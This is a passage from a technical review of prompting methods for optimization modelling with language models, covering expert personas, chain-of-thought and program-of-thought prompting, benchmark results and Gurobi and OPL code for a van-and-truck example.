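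| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

Mistral's score fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including extraction. Llama's large loss on MMLU included a drop from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The persona for those questions was a helpful assistant, since none of the eight experts fitted the subject. The model probably still had the knowledge, but Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, and the added text may have disrupted that choice. The test doesn't allow written work, so it is a poor guide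 to a task like modelling, where the answer is a page of mathematics or code.

For the reasoning-distilled models, the researchers report that every persona raised the average score in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the question. They attribute this to the extra text, which seems to prompt more reasoning, rather than to the expertise it describes. However, R1-Qwen-7B scored lower in writing and mathematics, and its overall MT-Bench score fell slightly.

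### Why the studies disagree

The best-known negative result on one-line roles comes from *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), which tested 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend, on 2,410 MMLU questions and four families of models. No role did significantly better than using no role. Roles from the same field as the question beat other roles by only about 0.4 percentage points.

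Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of the 162 roles would work best for each question, but the classifiers did little better than choosing a role at random. Choosing the best role each time would have raised accuracy considerably, because at least one role led to the right answer for almost any question. With so many roles, though, this could happen by chance, just as at least one of 162 people guessing at a four-option question would almost certainly be right.

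Later studies with more varied tasks are somewhat more favourable. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks, including the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Narrower experts did better, by about 0.8 points for each step in a sequence such as "mathematics", "real analysis", "properties of the ceiling function". In physics and engineering, expert personas either lowered performance or did not improve it.

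Irrelevant details lowered performance more. The researchers gave the models a name or a favourite colour and recorded the worst result from each group, which was sometimes almost 30 points below the result with no persona. These worst cases exaggerate the typical harm, but they are still a reason to leave the expert's name and life story out of a modelling prompt.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, also report some large gains. They combined a role with an instruction to think step by step, and compared this with the step-by-step instruction alone and with a bare question. Across 20 models and seven benchmarks, the role version beat the better of the two baselines in about two-thirds of cases. On AQuA, Gemma3-12B's score rose from 23.2% to 67.3%.

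AQuA has five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing, but the same model scored 85.2% on the word problems of GSM8K, so it could probably do the algebra. The scoring program takes the earliest text that looks like a valid answer, and the role may have led the model to state its choice in a form that the program could read. On GSM8K, the role added about 2 points. A role can also lower the score. GPT-4o mini fell from 78.7% on AQuA to 20.1%, about the rate for guessing, when given the role of a poet, while the role of a politician scored slightly higher than the best expert role.

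Some of the smaller gains come from reporting only the best result. For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of role and position in the prompt, which for most open-weight models means the best of six (two roles in three positions). If six equally good prompts had independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, about right for AQuA's 254 questions, the best would appear nearly 4 points better than it was. The true inflation is smaller because all six prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Even with this advantage, four of the five OpenAI models scored lower on GSM8K with a role than with the better baseline.

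The same problem affects their test of the word "expert". Removing the word lowered the score in 15 of 18 cases, but they had picked the starting prompt for its high score, so almost any change would tend to look harmful.

In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) show more clearly when a role helps, because they varied the number of solved examples. All their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some also assigned the role of a mathematics teacher. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the role raised Gemma2-9B's score from 37.5% to 75.3% when the prompt had no examples. With four examples, the model scored 81.2% without the role and 79.4% with it. The role and the examples seem to have given the model the same thing, most likely the form of a worked answer, and the examples did so more effectively. Without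 examples, the role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same problems by 5.2 points, even though the researchers report the best of five wordings.

Differences in task, model and persona length therefore explain much of the disagreement. A persona can improve little on multiple-choice recall, but in tasks with written answers it can change the layout and the amount of reasoning. Models trained to follow the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, respond more strongly to personas. Longer personas often have larger effects, whether good or bad. In Hu and colleagues' results, the long versions did the most harm on MMLU and helped the most with extraction.

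Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly affected Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU, but the same model lost 2.7 points in Hu and colleagues' full results. Persona length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since even Hu and colleagues' shortest personas lowered MMLU accuracy. The scoring method may explain it, but neither group tested this.

### The missing test on optimization problems

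None of these experiments asked for a formulation, and none compared an optimization-modelling prompt with a version that removed only the line assigning the role. Such a test may exist, but without one, the expected benefits (standard notation, explicit variable domains, fewer forgotten conditions) are plausible guesses. Systems such as Chain-of-Experts give each of several agents a role, but they also divide the work into stages, so their results don't isolate the effect of the role. A higher compilation rate also wouldn't show that a persona had led the model to include a constraint it would otherwise have missed.

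The test would need more problems than most benchmarks contain. Suppose a researcher runs both prompts on all 863 problems in the two optimization parts of Mamo, and the role fixes 30 formulations and breaks 20, for a net gain of 10 problems, or 1.2 percentage points. If the role had no real effect, each of the 50 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between fixes and breaks would have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7 problems. A gain of 10 is only about 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small to rule out chance.

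Counting specific errors would be more informative than measuring solution accuracy. The researcher could check how often each prompt produced the right variable domains, where a role is most likely to help, and compare constraint recall and precision to see whether the model had found real constraints or invented new ones. Two more prompts would help identify the cause of any improvement. One would assign an irrelevant role, such as a police officer, and the other would assign no role but directly instruct the model to state which variables must be whole numbers. If the direct instruction worked as well as the expert role, the user could leave the role out.

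## Chain-of-thought prompting: asking for reasoning before the formulation

The simplest chain-of-thought prompt is the basic prompt with one more sentence:

```
Think step by step before you write the formulation.
```

Like a persona, the added line contains no facts about the problem. But it makes the model write more before giving a formulation, and that extra text affects what the model can work out.

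### How written steps help

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. A conclusion that depends on a long series of intermediate results may need more than that. But every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in everything that follows. This splits a long calculation into a series of short ones. *A deeper look*, a guide from the solver company Gurobi, describes this as getting the model to generate text that it will use later.

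The order of the text matters for the same reason. In a Gurobi program, the line that creates a variable also sets whether it must be a whole number, and these lines come near the top. A model that starts with the code must choose the type of v before writing anything about boxes or capacities. The guide recommends asking for the mathematical notation first, which in the company's experience leads to better code.

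On the van-and-truck example, the reasoning might go like this:

```
The firm chooses the number of vans (v) and trucks (t).
The total cost is 90v + 200t.
At least 260 boxes must go, so 40v + 100t ≥ 260.
There are only 2 trucks, so t ≤ 2. Vans have no limit.
Two trucks carry 200 boxes and leave 60, which would fill 1.5 vans.
The firm can't hire half a van, so v and t must be whole numbers.
```

The number 1.5 is not in the problem. It is in the model's input only because the model calculated it in the fifth line, and it makes the whole-number rule much harder to miss. That rule is already written out when the model starts on the formulation.

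Reasoning can also introduce an error that a direct answer might have avoided:

```
A truck costs 200 for 100 boxes, or 2.00 per box.
A van costs 90 for 40 boxes, or 2.25 per box.
Trucks are cheaper per box, so the firm should use both: t = 2.
Two trucks carry 200 boxes, so the vans must carry the other 60: 40v ≥ 60.
The firm can't hire half a van, so v must be a whole number.
```

The arithmetic is all correct, and the last line even includes the whole-number rule. But the third line turns a rule of thumb into a constraint. As with the misread truck limit earlier, the solver returns 2 trucks and 2 vans, at a cost of 580 instead of 560. Cost per box is a reliable guide only when the vehicles are full. These four vehicles have room for 280 boxes, so the firm pays for 20 empty places.

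The later lines all build on t = 2, and nothing in them leads the model to recheck it. Testing could also miss the error, because the same reasoning gives the correct plan for 240 boxes.

### School mathematics, 2022 to 2026

Chain-of-thought prompting began with solved examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few questions in the prompt with worked solutions they had written by hand, and the model imitated the working on a new question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16% to 47%, at a time when making models larger had not solved the problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", without any examples, also improved performance on many kinds of problem.

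Newer models often reason in writing without being asked, so both techniques help less. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how much the techniques still help on GSM8K. They tested three small models: Mathstral, which Mistral AI tuned for mathematical reasoning, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each model answered the bare question, the question with the step-by-step cue, and the question after 1 to 16 worked examples chosen at random from the dataset. In another version, the models first used the cue to write the examples themselves.

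| Model | Dataset examples (best) | Bare question | Cue | Own examples with cue (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 84.4% |

The dataset examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points, even though the table shows the best of 20 variants. They raised Llama's score by 13 points. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples prompt a model to reason, but also make it copy an unfamiliar style and layout. A model that already reasons well gets only the distraction. Examples in the model's own style avoid most of the harm, which fits this explanation.

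The cue added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 points, or about 30 questions out of 1,300, for each of the other two models. One of Llama's replies without the cue suggests why it gained so much. Asked how much water was in a mixture of two drinks, it began with a wrong answer, 16 litres. It then worked out the correct figure, 15, but kept calculating and returned to 16. The cue puts the reasoning before the answer, where it can still affect what the model answers.

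Some apparent gains from examples came from the format of the answers rather than better reasoning. When a program searched Qwen's replies for an answer in the dataset's format, accuracy rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with 16. With one example, 96.5% of the replies had no answer in that format. When the researchers instead asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, the same one-example solutions scored 86.9%. Tests of formulations can have the same problem, because a program usually has to extract the code from a longer reply before a solver can run it.

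### The same request on optimization problems

Researchers use the name "chain-of-thought" for different kinds of modelling prompt. The one in *ASTOR* (2026) requests a mathematical model and Gurobi code, and includes Kojima's cue. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) uses three labelled stages, for analysis, model and code, and adds a checklist of what the mathematical model must contain, including the type of each variable. In *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026), the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step but keep the reasoning hidden. A language model without a separate reasoning mode may then write no steps at all, and so gain none of the benefit.

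Faulty benchmarks also make the effect harder to measure. For their 2025 survey, Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in seven benchmarks, and at least three experts confirmed each error. Some problem descriptions were illogical, some parameters were too poorly defined for the problem to have a solution, and some reference answers were wrong. In IndustryOR, at least 54% of the problems had an error.

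Such errors shrink the measured benefit of a better prompt. If a share e of the problems is faulty, and no prompt can match the reference answer on those, then

measured gain = (1 − e) × gain on the sound problems

On IndustryOR, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 4.6.

Xiao and colleagues removed the faulty problems and tested GPT-4o on the rest, with a standard prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt. In the table, ReSocratic is a set of 605 problems that a language model generated.

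| Benchmark | Faulty (at least) | Standard | Chain-of-thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 26.4% | 61.2% | 62.2% | +1.0 |
| NLP4LP | 21.7% | 73.6% | 74.7% | +1.1 |
| IndustryOR | 54.0% | 38.1% | 40.5% | +2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 24.3% | 42.9% | 39.2% | −3.7 |
| ReSocratic | 16.0% | 48.4% | 43.6% | −4.8 |
| Mamo Complex LP | 23.7% | 57.7% | 42.3% | −15.4 |
| Mamo Easy LP | 8.1% | 70.3% | 49.5% | −20.8 |

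The gains are tiny. The IndustryOR scores correspond to 16 and 17 correct answers out of 42, the size that *Co-Evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) gives for the cleaned set. The loss on ComplexOR is also a single problem, with 11 correct instead of 12 out of 28. Only the two Mamo results are too large to dismiss. On Mamo Easy LP, GPT-4o solved over 100 fewer problems with chain-of-thought.

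A later test did not reproduce those losses. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two prompts on GPT-4o. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% on Mamo Easy LP and from 58.8% to 59.9% on Mamo Complex LP, and the average over five benchmarks rose by less than one percentage point. The large losses in the survey therefore probably come from how its prompt was worded or how the replies were handled, rather than from the reasoning itself.

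Guan and colleagues, however, accept any answer within 5% of the reference, so they would mark the fractional van-and-truck plan, which is 4.5% below the true optimum, as correct. Forgetting a whole-number rule is one of the errors that reasoning should prevent, but this test would miss many such cases.

The two prompts may also have led GPT-4o to do much the same thing. Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason even when given a direct prompt. Guan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which either wrote the solver code directly or wrote its reasoning first. They tested the original model and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its code gave the right optimum.

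| Version | NL4Opt | Mamo Easy LP | Mamo Complex LP | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, code only | 59.2% | 83.9% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Original, reasoning first | 80.0% | 83.4% | 33.2% | 27.0% |
| Trained, code only | 76.3% | 90.0% | 20.4% | 18.0% |
| Trained, reasoning first | 84.1% | 88.2% | 36.2% | 31.0% |

Asking for reasoning first nearly doubled accuracy on Mamo Complex LP and slightly lowered it on Mamo Easy LP. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the paper's main results report only 55.1% accuracy for the original model on NL4Opt. The reasoning also included the mathematical formulation, which the code-only version skipped, so some of the gain may come from writing the formulation in ordinary notation before translating it into code, as Gurobi recommends.

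The written reasoning is a poor guide to what the code does. Two graduate students checked 516 of the original Qwen model's answers on another benchmark, OptiBench. The reasoning about constraints was correct in 24.6% of them, but the code implemented the constraints correctly in 58.3%. A user who read only the reasoning would reject many good programs and could presumably accept some bad ones.

### Do reasoning models write better formulations?

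*ORGEval* tested eight models on 394 tasks, using two descriptions of each of 197 problems. The three models trained to reason at length ranked last, although we would expect them to do better than the others if written steps help.

| Model | Type | Correct | Compile errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 54.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Ordinary | 54.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 52.3% | 1.8% |
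| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 51.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ordinary | 50.8% | 0.8% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 47.7% | 2.3% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 47.2% | 1.8% |

The comparison between the DeepSeek models is the most informative, because DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model. R1 solved 28 fewer tasks than V3. *ORGEval* suggests that a false statement early in the reasoning causes errors in later steps. The second van-and-truck trace shows how that could happen, but the main results contain no analysis of the models' reasoning, so this is a hypothesis that other results can test.

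Each problem in the same data has a structured description, which names the decision variables and the objective, and an unstructured one, which leaves the model to work them out. If cascading errors put R1 behind V3, the gap should be wider on the unstructured descriptions. But the gap was 13 problems on the unstructured descriptions and 15 on the structured ones.

The marking is another possible explanation. *ORGEval* compares the structure of formulations rather than their optimal values. It turns each formulation into a graph with a node for every variable and every constraint, and joins v to the box constraint, for example, with a link of weight 40. An algorithm then repeatedly labels each node based on its properties and its neighbours' labels, and two formulations count as equivalent if their final labels match. Different graphs can sometimes end up with the same labels, but the paper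 proves that this can't happen for a certain class of formulations, which includes every problem in its benchmark. The method takes about half a minute even for problems that no solver has yet solved.

It is also strict, because it ignores only differences in the names and order of variables and constraints. If a model adds a variable s for unused space and writes the box constraint as 40v + 100t − s = 260, with s at least 0, the answer counts as wrong even though the permitted plans stay the same. Reasoning models might reformulate problems in this way more often and so lose marks for correct work.

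If strict marking were the whole explanation, R1 should overtake V3 when a solver checks the answers. Two studies allow that comparison. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called SAGE and uses the same prompts for all the general models it compares with SAGE. *MiniOpt* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a different modelling language, Pyomo.

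| Benchmark | V3, SAGE study | R1, SAGE study | V3, MiniOpt study | R1, MiniOpt study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 87.8% | 86.4% | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Mamo Easy LP | 95.2% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 74.5% |
| NLP4LP | 87.6% | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| OptiBench | 85.1% | 77.4% | 64.1% | 66.9% |
| ComplexOR | 55.6% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| IndustryOR | 66.7% | 57.1% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Mamo Complex LP | 55.9% | 63.9% | 26.5% | 39.8% |
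| Average, with one more set each | 71.8% | 68.1% | 60.1% | 60.9% |

V3 keeps its lead in one study and narrowly loses it in the other, so strict marking may explain part of the result but not all of it. GPT-4o beat R1 in *ORGEval*, but R1 led by an average of 3.2 points in the SAGE study.

The results on the two Mamo sets are evidence against the cascading-errors explanation. If that explanation were right, R1 should do worst on Mamo Complex LP, because an early mistake can affect more steps in a longer problem. In both studies, however, R1 beat V3 on that set and lost to it on Mamo Easy LP. Written reasoning produced the same pattern for Qwen in Guan and colleagues' experiment. The pattern doesn't hold on every difficult set, since V3 also beat R1 on OptMATH, which only the SAGE study includes, and the two studies disagree on IndustryOR.

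Guan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models fail on easy problems because they overthink, but some of the failures may come from the output rather than the modelling. In the MiniOpt study, GPT-5 scored 58.1% on Mamo Easy LP, 27 points below V3. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 can't formulate high-school problems, and programs that don't run or don't print their results in the expected form would also lower the score.

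In *DeepOR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning models R1 and o3 both beat GPT-4o on all seven of their benchmarks. R1 led by 19.8 points on Mamo Easy LP and by 3.8 on Mamo Complex LP, the reverse of its pattern against V3. But the DeepOR study didn't test V3, which scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on Mamo Easy LP in the SAGE study. The choice of problems probably matters as well. *Co-Evolving Agent Architectures* notes that standard benchmarks don't always separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones, and uses BWOR, a set of 82 harder textbook problems, to do so.

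All these models are now old, and the gap between the two kinds has become harder to define. In the tests of direct prompting described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash were almost equally accurate, though one produced about 15 times as much text as the other.

### Training a model to reason about formulations

General reasoning models learn mostly from mathematics and programming, but Xiao and colleagues trained DeepOR specifically for optimization modelling. Their main obstacle was that existing datasets give the optimal value of each problem but not the reasoning that leads to a formulation.

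The researchers first had o3 solve 30 varied problems and discarded the wrong answers. Another model summarized each remaining solution as a list of short labels, such as "interpret terminology" or "write program", and merged the lists into a flowchart. The flowchart has 21 steps where a model writes a thought and 13 where it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the problem has quadratic constraints, to choose the next step. An ordinary language model then followed the flowchart to work through 10,000 problems, and its written reasoning became training data for Qwen3-8B.

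Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote five answers to each problem, and a small language model graded them against a checklist that covered whether the code ran, the optimum was right and the variables had the right types. The checklist gave partial credit, so the model could still learn from an answer with the wrong optimum. If all five answers were wrong, the flowchart produced new worked solutions for the model to learn from.

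DeepOR's eight-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% on Mamo Complex LP and 52.2% on IndustryOR, compared with 65.8% and 47.8% for o3. The cleaned sets are small, so each lead is only about two problems. Matching o3 with a model of this size is more striking than the leads.

The content of the reasoning clearly affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the flowchart with ordinary line-by-line reasoning, accuracy on Mamo Complex LP fell to 61.5%, slightly lower than the 62.7% they got by leaving out reinforcement learning. A hand-designed sequence of four steps from a method called CAFA reached 65.8%, nearly as high as the flowchart.

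SAGE structures the reasoning differently. The model first chooses a general approach, such as modelling flows through a network, then writes the formulation and finally checks that the parts fit together. The paper illustrates the need for this with an example in which goods can travel only along certain links between cities. A model that starts by defining a shipment for every pair of cities creates routes that don't exist, including one from a city to itself, and the program crashes. SAGE averaged 80.3% on the eight benchmarks, 12 points higher than R1, the model that wrote SAGE's training examples.

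Such structured reasoning can also be short. The smaller MiniOpt model, with 3 billion parameters, has to list the sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints before it writes any code. It averaged 59.7%, about one percentage point less than R1, while producing roughly a quarter as much output.

### When a request for reasoning still helps

Asking for reasoning first matters most when the model would otherwise go straight to the code, which is likely with small general-purpose models and with any prompt that ends in "output only the formulation". A user who needs clean code can still get the reasoning by asking the model to put the code in a marked block that a program can extract, as in Guan and colleagues' prompt.

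A capable ordinary model usually writes out some reasoning anyway, so the cue adds little. It should add even less to a reasoning model, but the studies above don't test this directly, because they compare reasoning models with ordinary ones rather than the same reasoning model with and without the cue. Problem difficulty also matters. On problems as simple as those in Mamo Easy LP, written reasoning didn't help Qwen, and R1 did worse than V3.

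For harder problems, the DeepOR results suggest naming the steps instead of asking for reasoning in general. That inference goes from training to prompting, so it needs its own test. For the van-and-truck example, such a prompt could read:

```
Before you write the formulation, list every rule in the text with the
inequality it leads to. For each variable, state whether a fraction
makes sense. Don't decide which plan is best, because the solver will.
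```

The question about fractions leads the model directly to the whole-number rule, which the first trace reached only because it happened to calculate 1.5 vans. The last sentence is meant to prevent the error in the second trace, where the model fixed the number of trucks before the solver could compare the plans.

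## Program-of-thought prompting: writing the reasoning as code

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model does its own arithmetic. Program-of-thought prompting leaves the arithmetic to a computer, which runs the program that the model has written. For the van-and-truck example, the prompt could read:

```
Write a Python program that states this problem as an optimization
model in Gurobi, solves it and prints the lowest cost.
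```

### The original idea

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) and *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) both presented the method in November 2022. Both groups showed a model a few questions with short Python programs as solutions, then ran the program it wrote for a new question. For example, to find how much of $23 remains after buying five bagels at $3 each, the model writes a program that stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies and subtracts. Running the program gives the answer, $8, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

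The advantage grows with the amount of calculation. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, while a program does all 50 in a short loop.

Most of the early tests used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Chen and colleagues raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% with chain-of-thought to 71.6% with programs. On FinQA, a set of questions about company accounts with numbers often in the millions, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. Gao and colleagues made GSM8K harder by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy with chain-of-thought fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while accuracy with programs fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%.

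Current models are much better at arithmetic, so these gains are now mostly of historical interest, but some of the follow-up experiments still show where the gains came from. When Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and work out the result without an interpreter, its accuracy on GSM8K was only 23.2%. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 60.2% when Chen and colleagues replaced descriptive variable names with letters such as a, b and c, and to 45.8% when they asked for a single equation instead of a program with several steps.

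Running a program doesn't correct a misreading of the question. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers on another set of financial questions. In 47% of them the model had assigned the wrong values to variables, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. In the van-and-truck example, giving the truck a capacity of 110 would be an error in the values.

### From calculating an answer to stating a problem

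In optimization, the program can call a solver:

```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB

van_cost, truck_cost = 90, 200

m = gp.Model()
v = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER)
t = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.INTEGER)
m.setObjective(van_cost*v + truck_cost*t, GRB.MINIMIZE)
m.addConstr(40*v + 100*t >= 260)    # boxes
m.addConstr(t <= 2)                 # trucks available
m.optimize()
print(m.ObjVal)
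```

The program prints 560. It doesn't need a line for "0 or more", because Gurobi gives every variable a lower limit of 0 by default.

The solver searches for the cheapest plan when the program reaches `m.optimize()`, so the language model only has to state the problem correctly. Without a solver, the language model would also have to write the search. That is easy here, since a loop over 0 to 7 vans and 0 to 2 trucks checks only 24 plans. With ten types of vehicle and up to seven of each, the same kind of loop would have to check more than a billion.

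Code can still do ordinary arithmetic before the solver starts. If the text gave a van's hire fee as 60 and its fuel cost as 30, the program could set `van_cost = 60 + 30`.

The name "program-of-thought" covers three practices. In the original, the model writes its reasoning as code, and the intermediate steps of that code lead to the answer. Many modelling prompts instead ask for a written formulation and then for code, so most of the reasoning is in the mathematics and the code is a translation. Other prompts ask only for "logic-based" steps. The program-of-thought prompt in the 2025 comparison of all six styles is of this third kind, since no program ran in that test. Codex scored 23.2% without an interpreter, which suggests that such a prompt can't be relied on to produce the gains of 2022.

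### What running the code reveals

The table shows what happens if the program above has one mistake.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| `trucks <= 2`, although the variable's name is `t` | Python stops at an undefined name |
| `v + t <= 2`, from misreading "only 2 trucks" as two vehicles in total | The solver finds the problem infeasible: no plan satisfies every constraint |
| `GRB.MAXIMIZE` instead of `GRB.MINIMIZE` | The solver finds no optimum, because one more van always raises the cost |
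| `<= 260` instead of `>= 260` | Cost 0, with no vehicles |
| No `vtype=GRB.INTEGER` | Cost 535 |
| No truck limit | Cost 560 |

The first three mistakes are hard to miss. A person would probably notice a cost of 0, but the software accepts it. Leaving out the variable type causes no error because Gurobi allows fractions by default. Without the truck limit, the program still prints the right answer.

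A correct formulation can still produce an infeasible result. If the firm really had two trucks and no vans, it couldn't move 260 boxes, and "infeasible" would be the right answer.

When generated code runs successfully, the chance that its answer is correct depends on how the code was produced. *IR2Solve* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o's Gurobi code on 153 problems from the corrected versions of IndustryOR and Mamo Complex LP. With a crude prompt that asked for code directly, 54 programs reached a solution, but 43 of those had the wrong value. With the paper's full method, which starts from a structured formulation, 115 reached a solution and only 10 were wrong. That error rate, 8.7% of the programs that reached a solution, is close to the 7.3% in the tests of direct prompting on newer models described earlier.

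### Text, Python and solvers as problems grow

A model can also try to solve a small problem entirely in text. To find out when this stops working, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (*OPT-Engine*, 2026) built a generator that produces problems of any chosen size. It covers ten standard types, five linear programs and five with whole-number or yes-or-no variables. For each problem, the generator draws random data, finds the true optimum with a solver and inserts the data into a text template. A language model then rewrites the text as a new scenario, and an automatic check compares the two versions.

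The researchers compared three prompts. Under the first, the model had to formulate the problem and solve it step by step in text. Under the second, it could write Python for the calculations but could not use a solver. Under the third, it had to write a mathematical model and then Gurobi code. The researchers used ten problems of each size and accepted answers within 0.1% of the optimum.

The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 on three of the problem types. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable combination of items that fits within a weight limit, and the network flow problem is to ship goods from warehouses to shops as cheaply as possible.

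| Problem | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Text only | 58.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| | Python without a solver | 85.0% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| | Solver | 91.7% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Knapsack | Text only | 89.2% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| | Python without a solver | 87.7% | 83.3% | 78.6% |
| | Solver | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Network flow | Text only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
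| | Python without a solver | 90.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| | Solver | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The model's written work shows why the text-only method fails on larger travelling salesman problems. With four cities there are only three possible round trips, and the model listed them all. With eight there are 2,520, so it started from one city and kept going to the nearest unvisited one, which gives a valid trip but often not the shortest. On the hard problems, 64% of the text-only answers were valid trips and 2% were optimal. On the hard network flow problems, by contrast, none of the text-only answers satisfied all the constraints.

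When the model had Python but no solver, only 52% of its answers to hard travelling salesman problems were valid, fewer than with text alone, but most of the valid ones were optimal. Chen and colleagues conclude that Python helps with individual calculations but doesn't ensure that the whole plan obeys the constraints.

The solver method needs a model that can write working code. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran in 86.4% of travelling salesman cases and every knapsack case. Programs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model, ran in 23.1% of cases of each type, and the model did better in text than with a solver as long as the problems were small. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its programs that ran to 99.6% on knapsack problems but only to 38.1% on travelling salesman problems. In 2022, Gao and colleagues similarly found that an early GPT-3 model that was weak at coding did better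 with chain-of-thought than with programs.

On existing benchmarks, which have smaller problems, the solver helped less. GPT-5.1 scored 54.7% in text and 61.1% with a solver on Mamo Complex LP, and 54.0% and 65.0% on IndustryOR. The text-only scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 on these two sets are doubtful because they are identical to those of the small Qwen model. Newer models can probably solve larger problems in text than GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 can, but as problems grow, the number of possible round trips will still become too large for them.

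Chen and colleagues also changed the problems to see what made the models fail. More technical wording had little effect, and neither did adding a fixed amount to the objective. Adding constraints lowered accuracy both in text and with a solver. In the knapsack problem, for example, they required exactly one of items 1 and 2, and reduced the capacity by 2 kg if item 3 was in the bag:

x₁ + x₂ = 1

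Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ C − 2x₃

Here xᵢ is 1 if item i is in the bag and 0 if not, wᵢ is its weight and C is the capacity. These constraints add no variables and barely affect the solver's work. Some of the failed formulations left constraints out, so the solver solved the wrong problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that models rely on familiar textbook versions and overlook what is unusual about a particular problem. Their result for objectives is less informative, since adding a fixed amount is about the simplest change possible.

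### Checking a model before it runs

Python leaves room for many mistakes that have nothing to do with the mathematics. An algebraic modelling language removes some of them, because its notation is close to that of a written formulation. In one such language, OPL, the van-and-truck example is:

```
dvar int+ v;
dvar int+ t;
minimize 90*v + 200*t;
subject to {
  40*v + 100*t >= 260;
  t <= 2;
}
```

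*Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* introduces PyOPL, a simplified relative of OPL, and SyntAGM, a system in which a language model writes PyOPL code. The prompt contains PyOPL's grammar and three solved examples similar to the new problem. A compiler then checks the mathematical model and its data for errors before the solver starts. If it finds a constraint of the form `a <= b <= c`, for example, it gives the line number and an instruction to split the constraint in two, and the language model tries again. Once the mathematical model compiles, a language model judges whether it fits the problem description.

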